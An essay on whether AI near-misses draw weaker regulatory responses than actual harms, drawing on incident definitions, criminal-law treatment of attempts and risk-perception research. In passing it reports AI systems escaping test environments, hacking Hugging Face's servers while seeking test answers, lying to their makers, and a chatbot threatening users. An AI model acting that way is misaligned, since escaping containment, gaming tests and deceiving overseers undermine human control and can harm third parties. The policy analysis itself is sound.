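# Why AI near-misses may draw a weaker regulatory response than actual harms

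## Near-misses, attempts and luck

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have collected reports of near-misses for decades. AI systems now produce them too, and governments have to decide how strongly to respond. Courts usually punish a failed attempt less than a completed crime, even when the two offenders did the same thing and put people in the same danger. If officials and voters judge AI near-misses the same way, dangerous behaviour by an AI system may draw little reaction until someone is hurt.

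In a hypothetical case, two companies that process prescriptions for pharmacies use the same AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks without a person approving each step, to clean up their servers. One night, the agent at each company mistakes the live prescription database for an old copy and sends a command to erase it. Both companies have the same safeguard, a filter that blocks mass deletions. At the first company, the filter stops the command, and an engineer reads about it the next morning. At the second, the cloud provider happens to be restarting the filter at that moment, so the command erases the database. Pharmacies turn patients away for four days, and the company loses $50 million.

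The two nights differed only in luck. The same agent made the same mistake at both companies, and both had bought the same filter. Suppose that filter is down for one minute in every hundred. Then when the command went out, each company had a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $500,000. By morning, only one of them had lost the money. That difference is outcome luck, the part of a result that the person who acted did not control.

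The answer would be different if the second company had switched off its filter to save money. The two companies would then differ in care as well as luck, and it wouldn't seem odd to treat the second more harshly. Two real events rarely differ in only one way, so anyone who compares them first has to work out how much of the difference was due to luck.

The pair raises the separate questions of whether governments and the public will respond less to the first company's night than to the second's, and whether they should. The answer to the first is a prediction, which evidence can support or refute. Someone who expects a weaker response may deplore it or think it right, perhaps because officials have limited time and people who have actually suffered come first.

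### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to give governments a shared vocabulary for these events. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, separates incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. That harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and Perset and Aranda explicitly include near-misses in this category. So the second company had an AI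 incident and the first had an AI hazard, although the same agent had made the same mistake at both. A serious incident involves something like a death or an irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure, and a serious hazard is one that could plausibly have led to a serious incident.

Perset and Aranda's term "hazard" covers much more than near-misses. It also includes risky features of a system's design, training or operating context, so a badly trained model can be a hazard before anything has happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes finer distinctions, with four stages. A hazard is a flawed condition inside the system, and a situation arises once that condition meets the outside world. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm, and a harm event is one that did. Under these definitions, a laboratory test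 that finds a dangerous capability in a model reveals a hazard, while a near-miss requires the flaw to come within reach of someone it could hurt.

Wei and Heim use "incident" for both of the top two rungs, including near-misses, whereas the OECD reserves the word for harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors compile from news reports, also accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incident and near-miss among the field's unsolved problems, and observes that policy definitions lean towards realised harm. A definition often determines who must report what to whom, and a regulator that never receives a report has nothing to respond to. If near-misses do draw a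 weaker response, part of the reason could therefore be that they go unreported, before any official has formed a view about luck.

Every definition also relies on the words "could have". The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near accidents as events that would have done harm "under slightly different circumstances", which leaves open how slight the difference must be. The restarted filter is an easy case because a minute's difference would have swapped the two companies' outcomes. If disaster had also required three further safeguards to fail and an engineer to ignore an alarm, the first company's night would look more like routine maintenance. Honest observers can disagree about which events count as near-misses, and a company with a reputation to protect has a reason to count fewer.

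### Three kinds of near-miss

Hospitals have debated these categories for longer than AI researchers have. The severity scale in *Analysis of Patient Safety Incidents in Primary Care* has separate levels for harm that staff intervened in time to prevent, errors that nobody prevented but that did no harm, and mild harm, followed by worse injuries. AI near-misses can be divided into the same first two categories.

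In some near-misses, a safeguard stops the harm. The deletion filter works, or a human reviewer spots a strange payment before it leaves the bank. The safeguard held, but everything before it failed. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone designed the safeguard for this danger and how many others were left behind it.

In other near-misses, chance prevents the harm. Suppose the filter had been down at both companies, but the first company's agent had mistyped the database's name and the command had failed. Nothing at the company would stop the next such command from destroying the database, so a lucky escape is more alarming than a caught error, even though neither does any damage.

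The remaining kind causes a small harm that could have been large, as when the agent erases one day of records and then crashes before erasing the rest of the database. This case is awkward to classify in the OECD's terms, because it is an incident (property was harmed) and, on a natural reading, also a serious hazard (far more could have been lost). Unlike the harmless cases, it gives officials a victim and a measurable loss. They may then base their response on that loss alone and overlook the records that could have been erased.

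Medical writers disagree about which events count as near misses. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* reserves the term for harm that a timely intervention prevented, and puts such events in a separate category because providers can learn from them. A Ugandan hospital survey, *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, also includes errors that caused no harm by chance. The broader definition suits AI better because the narrower one excludes the cases that raise the question about luck most directly.

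How a near-miss is classified depends partly on the observer. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, a piece for workplace-safety professionals, reports a distinction from the researchers Robin Dillon-Merrill, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin between "resilient" near-misses, where prevention worked, and "vulnerable" ones, where only luck prevented harm. It adds that the two terms describe ways of seeing an event more than kinds of event. The first company could truthfully announce that its safeguard had performed as designed, and a critic could truthfully reply that the company had been one restart away from catastrophe. An official who hears only the announcement may see no reason to investigate.

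### Why "attempt" fits AI imperfectly

In criminal law, an attempt occurs when someone acts with the intent to commit an offence but does not complete it, for example by firing at a neighbour and missing. An AI near-miss resembles an attempt in that a dangerous act could have caused harm but did not, though the resemblance is weaker than it first appears.

For one thing, there may be no one to charge. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, but an AI system is not a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act with no legal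 status, and sometimes with no identifiable human in charge.

An attempt also requires intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They propose holding the people and companies behind a program to objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended. Where a legal rule requires intention, they would have courts presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

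Gervais and Nay (2026) go further in *The Phantom Agent*. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents held on to goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, still without making the system a legal person.

Even if Gervais and Nay are right, and a court finds that an agent meant to get around a restriction when a safeguard stopped it, the punishment would still have to fall on a company, possibly one where no employee intended that. Convicting the company of an attempt would mean attributing the program's intent to people who did not share it.

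The people involved in AI incidents are usually careless or, at worst, reckless. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) classified a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database and linked 89 of them to AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased output. Most of the sample involved no intent to harm. The count leans toward unintentional harm because Hoffmann treated cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, and because news coverage determines which incidents enter the database. Hoffmann also warns that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of obvious danger in the middle. The overall finding is still believable, since few companies want their products to destroy customers' data.

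However, somebody did mean harm in at least 48 of Hoffmann's 200 cases, either by building a system for that purpose or by misusing an ordinary one; the public record did not show which. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 entries in the same database for *From Incidents to Insights* and found 44 that reported attempted or successful scams, almost all of them using deepfakes. A fraudster whose cloned voice fails to fool the bank has attempted fraud in the ordinary sense, so the comparison with criminal attempts fits this case. It does not extend to the firm that sold the voice-cloning tool without checks.

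That position is closer to endangerment, which means exposing others to a serious risk without intending harm. The standard example is a driver who takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and meets nobody. Judging such a driver involves asking how likely a crash was, how bad it would have been, and how easily the driver could have avoided the risk. These questions have the same answers for both prescription companies, which makes endangerment the better match for most AI near-misses. However, applying endangerment does not guarantee that the two companies will be treated equally. Ayres and Balkin mostly discuss responsibility for harms that have occurred, and the first company's customers have no loss to sue over.

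Because of this mismatch, a finding about how jurors treat a failed murderer does not carry over to a careless software company without further argument. The finding might even understate how weak the response to an AI near-miss would be. People can at least condemn a failed murderer's intention, but when a company was only careless and nobody was hurt, they have little to be angry about.

### What counts as a response

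A regulatory response is what authorities do after an event: inquiries, investigations, penalties, lawsuits and new rules. These do not always increase or decrease together, so whether one event drew a "weaker" response than another can depend on which of them is measured.

The simplest measure of regulatory response is speed, the number of days between the event becoming public and the first official act. Investigations vary in strength, from a letter requesting answers to a formal inquiry that can compel a company to hand over documents. Penalties include fines and binding orders, and lawsuits by public authorities can be grouped with them. A record of new rules should note the stage each has reached, because legislators announce many more bills than they pass. Public attention is also worth tracking because officials notice it, although it is not a government act. The OECD's *Trends in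 AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks it by sorting news reports into 14 themes and following each theme's share of coverage over time.

One case from Richards and colleagues shows how the measures come apart. In 2023 students at a New Jersey high school reportedly passed around AI-made fake nudes of their classmates. The police opened an investigation, lawmakers called for new legislation, and newspapers as far away as Britain picked up the story. Yet investigators had recovered no images, and the lack of evidence held them back. On attention and calls for new rules the response was strong, while the investigation had little to work with. (The girls' distress was real, so this was no near-miss, but a near-miss could easily produce the same mixture.)

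Attention is also hard to measure. Richards and colleagues chose not to use the number of articles filed under an entry in the AI Incident Database, because one prolific contributor had told them that the search for articles stopped when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

In their results, whether an incident drew a response, and what kind, depended on who had built the system and who had been harmed, as well as on how severe the harm was. Having a known company to blame did not reliably lead to more accountability, and some of the strongest demands for action followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. So if a near-miss at an obscure firm draws a weaker reaction than a disaster at a famous one, the difference may have little to do with the luck that prevented harm.

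The large number of near-misses causes a similar difficulty. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Suppose an AI regulator investigated half of all harmful events and one near-miss in a hundred. If most of the near-misses had risked very little, the regulator might be assigning staff according to danger rather than discounting events that luck kept harmless. The fair comparison is between events that carried the same danger, like the two deletions.

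Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for AI. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for monitoring near-misses. The public learns only of those that a company disclosed or a journalist found, and these are probably more dramatic than the rest. Official reactions to them may therefore make governments look more attentive to near-misses than they are.

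## Will a near-miss move governments? Two predictions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its newest models could hack when the models broke out of the test environment, reached the open internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the test answers and took tens of thousands of automated actions along the way. Nobody died and no hospital lost service, but the break-in itself was a harm, so the event belongs with the near-misses that do a small harm and could have done a large one.

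Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a former British AI official, Theo Bearman, calling the hack "a quintessential warning shot". People who work on AI risk have long argued about whether warning shots will prompt governments to act, but they don't all use the phrase the same way. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe that makes people worry more about the next one. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, however little harm it does. Bearman was using "warning shot" in roughly this looser sense.

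In a third usage, an event is a warning shot only if it changed people's minds. That makes "warning shots change minds" true by definition, so it can't serve as a prediction. Asking about near-misses is safer because whether an event is a near-miss doesn't depend on how people react to it.

### The case for a shrug

By August 2025, AI models had lied to their makers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. In 2010, someone worried about AI could still hope that such behavior would get the world's attention. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the world's response as, more or less, "a collective shrug". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so they do not welcome this response.

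Their explanation is that the early signs came in the least worrying form possible. The models tried to escape only in a small fraction of runs, in contrived scenarios, and may have just been playing a role. Later attempts will be a little more competent, but by then an AI trying to escape will no longer be news.

Failed attempts also tend to look foolish. An AI system caught trying to manipulate someone has done it badly, and people may find the attempt funny. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. People shared the transcripts as jokes, Microsoft adjusted the product, and the episode came to look like a minor bug.

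The Hugging Face hack fits this argument poorly, since the models had plainly done something difficult. But a near-miss that makes the models look impressive may not lead to regulation either. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, observed that OpenAI had presented its failure as proof of how capable its models were: "The apology doubles as an advertisement". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington pushing for a quick rollout of the model involved.

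Some campaigners for a pause in AI development add that a warning works only on people who already know what it would mean. On this view, ChatGPT's release in 2022 shocked people mainly because they had firmly believed that computers couldn't hold a conversation. Without that kind of preparation, people can fail to recognize even a real disaster as a warning. When the second prescription company loses its database, the pharmacies hear that there is an outage. The cloud provider blames maintenance, and the company's lawyers blame the cloud provider. By the time an engineer traces the deletion to an AI agent, most people have settled on an explanation and stopped following the story. The near-miss at the first company would get even less attention.

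An event leads to a new rule only if six conditions hold. The event must come early enough for governments to act, and suddenly enough that people notice it. It must surprise them, and they must connect it with AI. They must then want AI restrained, when they could as easily want more of it (an AI-driven cyberattack, for example, could increase demand for AI-driven cyberdefence). And somebody must have a workable proposal ready. If each condition had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because the conditions aren't independent. If an event is shocking enough to surprise people, for instance, reporters will also trace it to its cause.

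The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, visible events that push a problem onto the political agenda. In his theory, such events are fairly rare, the public and officials learn of them at about the same time, and their harm falls on a particular place or group. A focusing event gives people who already wanted change a chance to push for it. Identifiable victims help because they can testify at hearings and their elected representatives have to answer to them. Groups that are content with the existing rules try to block the change.

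The technology industry's reaction to the hack may be an example. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations that pledged to develop open security tools. Platformer judged this to be mostly a lobbying effort to present open-source models as safety tools while pressure to restrict them grew.

Under Birkland's theory, a near-miss can count as a focusing event, because the definition includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later. But it is hard to persuade legislators with a near-miss, because advocates have no victims to point to and must argue from that possibility alone.

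Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Millions of people died and nobody could rule out a laboratory leak, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. The pandemic is an unreliable guide to AI, because its origin stayed in dispute and it spread worldwide over months, unlike the sudden, local disasters that Birkland studied. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* also points to the misinformation and political polarisation that surrounded the pandemic.

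COVID-19 was also an actual harm rather than a near-miss. If governments do little after millions of deaths, the lack of harm can't explain why they do little after a near-miss. Someone could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about governments shrugging and still deny that near-misses draw a *weaker* response than harms, because both might draw hardly any.

Their standard for success is also very high. A fine and a reporting duty after a near-miss would be a substantial regulatory response by most measures, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. They accept that a minor catastrophe could set off a harsh reaction if people in government were ready to use it, as some American officials used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq.

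### The case that a scare is enough

The psychologist Paul Slovic offers a reason to expect a stronger response to a near-miss. He argues that people respond not only to the damage an accident does but also to what it reveals about future risk, which he calls its signal value. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more alarm than a train crash that kills dozens. People think they understand trains, but the reactor accident suggests to them that the experts do not have the technology under control and that something worse is coming.

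Slovic helped develop a broader theory of such reactions. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers an explanation for why events that experts rate as minor often provoke strong public concern and large economic effects. In this theory, news of an event passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners and ordinary conversation, and each can amplify or weaken the perceived risk. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure, yet the accident reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way.

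AI looks like a technology with high signal value. Few people understand how AI models work, and even their developers can't fully explain their behavior. When a model breaks into another company's servers without being told to, an observer can reasonably wonder what the next one will do. But signal value should fall as a technology becomes familiar, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. And because the theory allows a signal to be weakened as well as strengthened, it can explain a weak reaction after the fact as easily as a strong one. It gives reasons why a near-miss could matter more than its damage, but it can't be used to predict how often that will happen.

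Other AI-safety advocates argue that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years without one, and especially quickly in 2026. They think most people would care about the danger if they noticed and understood it. Less harmful events such as the Hugging Face hack can draw some of the missing attention, and so can deliberate efforts like public statements by experts. Job losses could also turn voters against AI, even if no system ever escapes human control.

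These advocates also think that comparisons with oil spills and plane crashes are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for such disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives weren't at stake. An AI that could kill everyone threatens politicians too, and if they came to believe this, they might treat it like a possible war. The advocates' favourite precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

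The atomic bomb is a weaker precedent than it seems, because governments can take a technology seriously without restraining it. Those that grasped the bomb's power early raced to build it, and they proposed international control only after Hiroshima.

Recent AI incidents offer better support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) compares the Hugging Face hack with earlier events that got far less attention, some of which did more damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic-violence victims. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed deep in a 244-page document that a model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. Neither event drew a reaction comparable to the one after the Hugging Face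 hack, when a House subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing and fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

The essay suggests this happened because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves told the public that the July incidents mattered, and because an AI breaking out of a laboratory makes a good story. If so, the harm an event causes may affect the reaction less than who describes the event and how. The comparison is loose, however. The victims of the larger theft were in Mexico, while the reactions being compared were mostly American. A human directed that attack, which made the AI look like a tool. OpenAI's model had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, so the July hack may have drawn more attention partly because it revealed a more dangerous ability.

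### Where the predictions part

Both sides think that a near-miss achieves little unless somebody has prepared the public or at least explains the event well. Both could also be partly right, since a near-miss might provoke a real response and the same event with victims might provoke a much larger one. They still have four disagreements that evidence could narrow.

The outcome effect is the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. If it is strong, officials who know all about both prescription companies will still go easier on the one that had the near-miss. Experiments on punishment can measure this. If people chose nearly the same penalty for both companies, the shrug prediction would lose some of its support, but not all, because participants in an experiment learn about both incidents, while outside it many people would hear only about the one that caused harm.

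Even a strong outcome effect among people judging people might not carry over to machines and the firms that build them. Someone who expects a weak response to near-misses can argue that the effect should be stronger for AI, since carelessness gives people less to condemn than malice does. But fear can prompt regulation, much as blame prompts punishment in a criminal trial. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, conceded that "AI doomers" had a point, which is slight evidence that the hack reached people whom safety campaigners had not already persuaded. A better test would give people a lucky and an unlucky version of the same mistake, made sometimes by a person and sometimes by an AI system. If luck affected their judgments of the AI system just as much, fear of machines would not be making up for the missing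 harm.

The sides also disagree about whether a narrow escape reassures people or alarms them. Peter Sandman (2014), a risk-communication consultant, concludes from the research that reassurance is much more likely, except after vivid scares such as Three Mile Island. He thinks the reaction depends on what people already know. A safety engineer knows roughly how often a given lapse ends in an accident, so another lapse is a reminder of the danger. Most people don't know this, so they take each harmless lapse as evidence that such lapses are harmless, an inference Sandman calls rational. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin say instead that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of what follows (abstract in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

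A near-miss shows both that the dangerous event can happen and that it did little damage this time. Suppose an official expects an AI model to break out of testing once a century and guesses that one breakout in ten would be serious, which makes one serious accident every thousand years. Then a model breaks out and does little damage, and the official starts to expect one breakout a year. If the official treats the original guess as equivalent to ten past breakouts, one of them serious, the new case lowers it to one in eleven. The expected wait for a serious accident drops from a thousand years to eleven. After ten more harmless breakouts, the guess falls to one in 21 and the expected wait lengthens to 21 years.

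The first near-miss of its kind should alarm a reasonable person, and later ones should be slightly reassuring if nothing else has changed. But AI models have usually become more capable between near-misses, so a harmless breakout by a weak model is little evidence that a breakout by a strong one would be harmless. If people who had read about an AI near-miss wanted fewer precautions than people who had read nothing, that would be evidence against the prediction that a scare is enough. Wanting more would count against the prediction that near-misses will be shrugged off.

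The last disagreement is about how to read the record, which so far offers some support to both sides. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force was brand new, so it might have made that demand anyway.

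Binding law has been slower to appear. On 15 September, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) described two senators from opposite parties pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Outside the United States, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report a near-miss.

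Someone who expects near-misses to bring little regulation can dismiss letters and bills as noise, while someone who expects governments to act can call them the first stage of a law. To avoid explaining away every result, both need to say in advance what would count against their predictions. The first prediction would suffer if officials adopted a binding rule or a penalty because of a near-miss, before anyone had been seriously hurt. The second would suffer if a run of near-misses produced only letters and stalled bills, and a comparable event with victims then produced a law within months. Neither side could blame a failed prediction on an unready public or an event that wasn't frightening enough, unless it had said beforehand how ready the public or how frightening the event had to be.

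## Should the law punish a failed attempt less?

Russell Christopher writes in *Does Attempted Murder Deserve Greater Punishment Than Murder?* that almost every jurisdiction punishes completed crimes more severely than failed attempts, and that perhaps most criminal-law theorists disagree with the practice. If the theorists are right, and their reasons also apply to careless companies, a government that dismisses the first prescription company's night is repeating the same mistake. If they are wrong, a weaker response to near-misses may be appropriate.

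Most of the theorists' arguments are about what an offender deserves. But a regulator's main task is to prevent harm, so an argument that would persuade a sentencing judge may be useless to an agency that oversees AI.

### How legal systems grade attempts

For centuries the common law, the rules that English and later American judges built up case by case, had no general offence of attempt. Judges first recognised one in 1784. Until then, "a miss was as good as a mile", according to a line quoted in a criminal-law textbook's chapter on *General Principles*. After 1784, an attempt was at first only a misdemeanour, a minor offence, whatever crime the person had tried to commit.

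American reformers later tried to remove most of this discount. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a template for state legislatures that the institute first adopted in 1962. Under section 5.01, a person commits an attempt if he does what would be a crime if the facts were as he believed, such as buying goods that he wrongly thinks are stolen. He also commits one if he does everything he thinks necessary to bring about a forbidden result and fails, or if he takes a "substantial step" towards a crime without finishing it. Common-law courts had usually considered how close the person came to success, but under the Code, the test is how far he has gone from the start. *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* (Robinson and Darley, 1998) gives the example of a fraudster who asks a secretary to type the first letter in an elaborate scheme, which would not have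 been an attempt at common law but could be one under the Code.

Section 5.05 puts an attempt in the same grade as the offence attempted, except for the most serious felonies, such as murder, where the attempt drops one grade. This lowers the ordinary maximum sentence from life to ten years. A court can also reduce the grade if the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the person was a real danger to the public.

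Thirty-four states enacted new criminal codes between 1962 and 1983, all influenced by the model to some degree. Yet by 1994 only a few had adopted equal punishment for attempts (Kadish, *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*). Hawaii was one of them. Its provision on *Grading of criminal attempt* (Hawaii Revised Statutes, 1972) put every attempt in the same class as the completed crime, with a lower sentence only for attempted murder. California, by contrast, generally halved the penalty. The philosopher Joel Feinberg points out in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* that some British jurisdictions let the sentencing judge decide how much to reduce the penalty.

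### When nobody meant any harm

The Code's equal treatment applies to people who meant to do harm, but its ordinary maximum prison terms follow a different pattern for people who were careless with someone's life.

| What the person did | If the harm occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to kill | Murder: life | Attempted murder: 10 years |
| Tried to cause serious injury | Aggravated assault: 10 years | Aggravated assault: 10 years |
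| Recklessly endangered a life | Manslaughter: 10 years | Reckless endangering: 1 year |
| Negligently endangered a life | Negligent homicide: 5 years | No general offence |

A reckless person knows about an unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. If two people recklessly take the same risk with a stranger's life and only one of them causes a death, that person faces ten times the other's maximum sentence. Luck matters more than fault here, because even someone who kills through negligence faces five times the maximum for someone who recklessly endangers a life but causes no death.

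Kadish gives the example of Malone, a Pennsylvania man who played a version of Russian roulette in which he and a friend took turns firing at each other with one round in the revolver. On Malone's turn the gun went off and killed his friend, and a court convicted Malone of second-degree murder. If the round had been in another chamber, he might have faced a minor firearms charge or no charge at all. Traditionally, reckless endangerment was a crime only in particular settings such as driving.

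Endangerment is also the closest legal match for most AI near-misses, so the criminal law reduces punishment for the absence of harm most in the area that matters most for AI. Even the Code's general offence would be hard to use against the first prescription company. It covers only danger of death or serious injury, so a prosecutor would have to show that patients could have been seriously harmed without their medicine and that someone at the company knew of the risk.

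A company cannot go to prison, but the Code's basic fines have the same ten-to-one ratio, with a limit of $10,000 for manslaughter and $1,000 for reckless endangering. Both are trivial sums for a large AI developer. But the Code also allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained from the offence, and this limit does not depend on luck in the same way, because a company that saved $2 million by omitting a safeguard saved it whether or not anything went wrong.

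### Harm or state of mind

Robinson and Darley call the common law's approach objectivist and the Code's approach subjectivist. Objectivists treat the harm as central to the offence, so whether it occurred matters greatly, but they will also punish someone who came close to causing it. For subjectivists, only the person's culpable state of mind counts, though they require some act to show that the person was willing to carry out the intention. They also consider the kind of harm the person had in mind, since planning a killing is worse than planning a robbery.

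A legal system has to decide both what counts as a crime and how severely to punish it. Robinson and Darley argue that someone can consistently be a subjectivist about the first decision and an objectivist about the second, the combination their survey respondents favoured.

The two views differ most clearly when the harm was impossible. Kadish describes a hunter who shot out of season at a straw deer that a game warden had set up as a decoy. The court held that he had not attempted to take a deer. An objectivist can agree because no deer was in danger, but a subjectivist would reply that the hunter had done everything he could to kill one.

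A laboratory test in which an AI model tries to break out of a simulated network is much like the case of the straw deer. But the developer who set up the test, like the warden, knew that nothing real was at stake. Only the model was mistaken, and no court can convict a model. A regulator can still investigate without a conviction, and has enough reason to, because a model that attacks a simulated network may later attack a real one.

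The older approach could help a regulator rank near-misses. A common-law test for attempts weighed how grave the intended offence was, how near the act came to completing it, and how likely it was to succeed. A safety engineer might use similar criteria, with "possible harm" in place of "intended offence". A strict subjectivist would have less basis for a ranking, since everyone at both prescription companies could have been guilty of nothing worse than inattention.

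### The case for equal punishment

Feinberg imagines two men who hate their enemies equally, have the same intention and take the same careful aim. One kills his enemy. The other misses because a mosquito lands on his nose as he pulls the trigger. The first man could face life imprisonment or death, while the second would typically get five years or less. Feinberg thinks this difference is arbitrary because the second man deserves no credit for the mosquito. If punishment should be proportional to blame, the two should get the same sentence.

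He proposes a single offence, "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior", that would cover killing, trying to kill, and creating an unreasonable risk of killing, whether or not the person was aware of the risk. A court could convict even if nobody died. Courts could still distinguish deliberate from careless conduct, or better from worse motives. The proposal doesn't require harsher sentences overall. If murder carried forty years and attempted murder ten, a legislature could set both at ten, twenty-five or forty.

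Feinberg's argument only partly applies to a regulator, because it depends on blame. Suppose both prescription companies had bought the best filter on the market and could not have known that it stopped working during restarts. Neither would deserve punishment, but a regulator would still want to know about the fault and might order both companies to fix it. Feinberg's complaint about arbitrariness does apply to regulators, at least when they impose fines. Companies have to plan their safety spending in advance, and they can't do that well if the same lapse brings a ruinous fine one year and no reaction the next.

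Kadish tests the lighter punishment for failed attempts against the goal of preventing crime. He describes a father who stabbed his son, served several months for it and was out on parole when the son died of the wound. Prosecutors then charged the father with murder. He had done nothing further in the meantime, and his son's death did not make him more dangerous. Kadish argues that if punishment is meant to protect the public from dangerous people, the death was irrelevant to how long the father should be locked up.

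This reasoning applies to AI systems at least as well as to people. The first company's agent is as likely as the second's to mistake a live database for an old copy next week, so an order to take the agent offline until someone has fixed it makes equal sense at both companies. The first company may need the order more, because the second has just lost $50 million and already knows that something is wrong.

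The other way punishment can prevent crime is by deterring people in general, and here Kadish separates intended harm from risk-taking. Someone who shoots to kill expects to succeed, so it is at least arguable that the penalty for murder already does the deterring and a lighter penalty for failure costs little. Someone who takes a risk expects to get away with it. If the penalty applies only when harm occurs, the risk-taker will discount it by how unlikely the harm seems. Suppose a company could save $200,000 by doing without a second filter, which would leave a 1-in-100 chance of disaster and a $10 million fine. The expected fine is only $100,000, so the company has a financial reason to go without. Kadish concludes that the threat keeps its full force only if punishment follows whether or not the harm occurs. (The economist Steven Shavell has analysed this kind of deterrence problem formally.)

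Kadish's argument is therefore stronger for careless companies than for murderers. But it depends on the authorities finding out about risks that caused no harm, and a company that expects to be penalized for a near-miss has a reason to hide it.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend equal treatment with an example that Grant Lamond examines in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*. A gang straps a kidnapped man in front of a rifle loaded with nineteen blanks and one live round, in an order nobody knows. Twenty recruits each pull the trigger once, and the man dies. Alexander and Ferzan say that whoever fired the live round is no more culpable than the other nineteen. Lamond replies that the example proves less than it seems to, because all twenty joined an enterprise certain to kill the man, so it is natural to hold all of them responsible for his death. He also thinks it matters that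 nobody can tell which recruit killed him.

A version with companies avoids both objections. Suppose a hundred unconnected companies use the same agent and the same filter, and each agent sends the same mistaken command at some point during the year. On average, one company loses its database, and everyone knows which one. Someone who believes results affect blame can still say that this company did something worse than the others. But a regulator who deals only with that company leaves ninety-nine others running the same agent behind the same filter. The regulator has reason to deal with them too because they are still dangerous, regardless of what they deserve.

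### The case that results matter

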